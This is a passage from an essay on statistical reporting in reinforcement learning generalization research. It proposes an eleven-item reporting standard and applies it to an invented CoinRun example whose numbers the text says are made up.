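Some recent evidence supports including ease of tuning in the score. *Beyond Success Rates* tested four algorithms that learn from recorded data, using 64 combinations of two settings and five seeds per combination. In a maze task, the best combination for an algorithm called CRL succeeded 83% of the time, and the best for GCIVL 74%. For CRL, 66% of the combinations came within a tenth of its best score, but for GCIVL only 3% came that close to its own best. For a user who can't search over settings, the difference between the two algorithms would be much larger than the difference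 between their best scores.

The share of good settings can mislead on its own. In another task, a quarter of CRL's combinations came within a fifth of its best score, but that best score was only 19%. Researchers should report both the share and the best score if they have them.

A report can at least state how much tuning each method received. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that each tuning run tried 200 settings and that the tuning seeds were separate from those used for the final results. This takes two sentences and tells readers that the settings were not chosen for doing well on the final seeds.

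### What papers report now

There are few counts of what researchers report, and they are old. *NIPS* (2018), a review of machine learning papers, found that 3% used a formal test to compare a new algorithm with a suitable baseline and 32% gave confidence intervals. None of the papers with intervals explained the mathematics behind them or cited a source for it. The NeurIPS 2022 survey counted kinds of experiment, not numbers of runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice, based on a general impression rather than a count, and still describes reproducibility as a significant concern.

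NeurIPS now has authors complete a checklist. Under its guidelines, reproduced in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also report the data splits, the settings and how they chose them. Authors don't have to release code, according to the guidelines in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), but they must offer some reasonable way to reproduce the results.

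These are good questions, but a paper can satisfy the checklist and still leave its main result uncertain:

- *Focal Reward* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question about error bars, and explains that its authors did not repeat all training runs because of the cost. The explanation is honest, but a reader who sees only the "Yes" could assume that the error bars cover training.
- *CIG* (2026) uses five seeds and calls the IQM with bootstrap intervals the accepted method in the field. With five runs per task, such intervals are about 11% too narrow for a mean, however many tasks there are.
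- *XQCfD* (2026) uses ten seeds and shows the 10th to 90th percentiles of the bootstrap. This is an 80% interval, about two-thirds as wide as a 95% one.
- *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 99% intervals from ten seeds, calculated as if the variance were known. With the usual correction for ten runs, they are really about 97% intervals.

### A reporting standard

The table proposes eleven items for a report on generalization. The last column shows whether each item is a recommendation or practice taken from existing studies, or an inference based on Procgen, CoinRun and similar cases.

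| Item | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The claim, and whether the test levels are held out or shifted | A good score on one kind of level says little about the other | Inference |
| 2. The generator's settings and the numbers of all training and test levels | "Tested on Procgen" can refer to several different test sets | Inference |
| 3. Raw scores for every game | Readers can apply their own scale and average | Jordan and colleagues, 2020, who recommend results for every environment |
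| 4. A floor from a policy that doesn't learn, and a blind or goal-specific floor | An agent can beat chance without the ability or goal in question | Inference |
| 5. The source of every ceiling | Some agents can beat a "maximum" that comes from another agent | Inference |
| 6. The tuning budget of every method | A new method can easily beat an untuned rival | Henderson and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues |
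| 7. Separate numbers of runs, levels and repeated tests | Each reduces a different part of the uncertainty | *Memory or a Clock?* |
| 8. Intervals, with their confidence level, method and source of variation | Very different intervals can look the same in a figure | Colas and colleagues and the NeurIPS checklist |
| 9. Results for each level and for the worst levels | An average can hide levels that an agent always fails | Inference from the worst-level tests of Rutherford and colleagues |
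| 10. A main metric fixed before any results exist | Researchers could otherwise pick the metric that favours their method | *Memory or a Clock?* |
| 11. The scores of all runs | Readers can recalculate the result | Agarwal and colleagues, and *Memory or a Clock?* |

The inferences have less support than the other items. For example, no experiment has compared papers that publish a blind floor with papers that don't. The case for them is that a missing floor, ceiling or level number has already caused misreadings in published work.

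### The standard applied to one CoinRun result

Suppose researchers invent a training method meant to make agents go for the coin. They compare it with standard training on 1,000 levels. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Test | Standard training (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 91 | 90 |
| Coin moved | 58 | 70 |
| Coin moved, on the usual route (500 levels) | 94 | 89 |
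| Coin moved, off the usual route (500 levels) | 22 | 51 |
| Coin moved, each agent's worst 10% of levels | 0 | 3 |
| Coin moved but invisible | 56 | 55 |

Their report would contain these entries:

1. **Claim:** The new method makes agents pursue the coin more when it has moved. The test levels are shifted.
2. **Levels:** Easy mode. Training uses levels 0 to 9,999, with the coin at the right-hand end. Testing uses levels 1,000,000 to 1,000,999, and the program that moves the coin is public.
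3. **Raw scores:** With the coin moved, the average returns are 5.8 and 7.0 out of 10.
4. **Floors:** On the levels with a moved coin, a random policy gets it 29% of the time and a script that runs and jumps right gets it 54% of the time. The goal-specific floors are the agents' own scores with the coin invisible. In that test, 88% of attempts with standard training and 87% with the new method still reached the end of the level.
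5. **Ceiling:** 100%, from the rules. A program checked that every coin was reachable.
6. **Tuning:** 20 settings per method with three runs each, scored on 200 other levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
7. **Sample:** Ten new runs per method, 1,000 levels, and ten attempts per level by each agent.
8. **Interval:** The new method increases pursuit of the coin by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. The interval covers variation between training runs on these levels.
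9. **Levels in detail:** A public file gives each agent's success rate on each level. Five attempts select an agent's worst levels, and the other five provide the score.
10. **Main metric:** Success with a visible coin minus success with an invisible one, compared between methods. A dated public plan named this metric before training began and set 5 points as the smallest gain worth reporting.
11. **Runs:** All 20 main runs and 120 tuning runs are public.

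The 13 points come from (70 − 55) − (58 − 56). To calculate the interval, the researchers first compute the main metric for each agent. Suppose its standard deviation is 4 points with standard training and 6 with the new method. The standard error of the difference is then √(4²/10 + 6²/10), or 2.3 points. Using Welch's method, they multiply this by 2.12 to get an interval of 4.8 points either way.

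A claim about new levels needs a slightly wider interval. If the gain varied from level to level with a standard deviation of 40 points, sampling 1,000 levels would add a standard error of 40 / √1,000, or 1.3 points. The interval's half-width would grow from 4.8 to about 5.5 points.

A paper could have summarized the same experiment in two very different ways. The methods appear equal on ordinary levels, but with the script's score as the floor, the new method appears (70 − 54) / (58 − 54) = 4 times as good as standard training. The full report supports neither summary as a claim about goals. It also shows that the new method gets the coin less often than standard training does when the coin is on the usual route.

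### Cost, rigidity and empty compliance

The strongest objection is the computing time required. Ten runs of each of two methods on all 16 Procgen games in easy mode take about 960 hours on a graphics processor, at three hours per run. A hundred runs of each take 9,600 hours, or 76,800 in hard mode. Tuning can take longer than the final runs. In the invented CoinRun study, the main runs take 60 hours and tuning takes 360. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) states that its authors lacked the resources to repeat full training runs, and that this is common for large agents.

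Most of the standard takes little effort to meet, however. Reporting the number of levels, the raw scores and the source of a ceiling adds a few lines of text, random play takes minutes, and extra test levels need no extra training. Tuning, training runs and blind floors that require training take much more compute. Researchers who lack that compute can make a narrower claim, for example about one trained agent instead of the method. Patterson and colleagues call this kind of work a demonstration and consider it valuable as long as nobody presents it as a scientific comparison.

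The standard allows for differences between studies. It doesn't set a number of runs, and Henderson and colleagues also decline to recommend one. Under the standard, researchers state how many runs they used and show the resulting interval. If an item doesn't apply, they can say so in one sentence. For instance, a study of a single hand-designed level has no worst levels to report.

It is harder to prevent researchers from completing the form without giving useful information. Asking for numbers helps, because "ten runs, 1,000 levels, ten attempts" tells readers far more than "Yes". If researchers also report the scores from every run, readers can recalculate the intervals. But readers can't tell from a form whether researchers chose a weak baseline. Reviewers may also punish a paper that admits to three runs and accept one that is vague about them, so the standard will work only if they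 treat leaving out a number as worse than reporting a small one.

### A minimum version for small budgets

A student with one graphics processor could do the following for a comparison of two methods in one game:

- State one claim, and write down the main metric and the checkpoint rule in a dated file before training.
- Try the same few settings for both methods, on validation levels from the training distribution.
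- Train five new agents per method, and list all ten scores instead of only the averages.
- Test every agent once on the same 500 or more levels, and publish the level numbers.
- Measure random play and a simple script on these levels. Then test the trained agents with the relevant object hidden, which requires no extra training.
- Give the raw scores, the source of any ceiling, and a 95% interval for the difference by Welch's method.
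- Release the result of every episode. Leave out claims about the worst levels, because one attempt per level is not enough to identify them.

In Procgen's easy mode, the ten main runs take about 30 hours. Trying five settings once for each method takes another 30.

Five runs per method can establish only large differences. If scores vary as much as those of the audit's small memory-free agents, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the interval for the difference extends about 12 points either way. With three runs, it extends about 19. A student who finds a gain of 6 points should report that the experiment doesn't show whether the new method helps. The published runs would still be useful because others could add to them.
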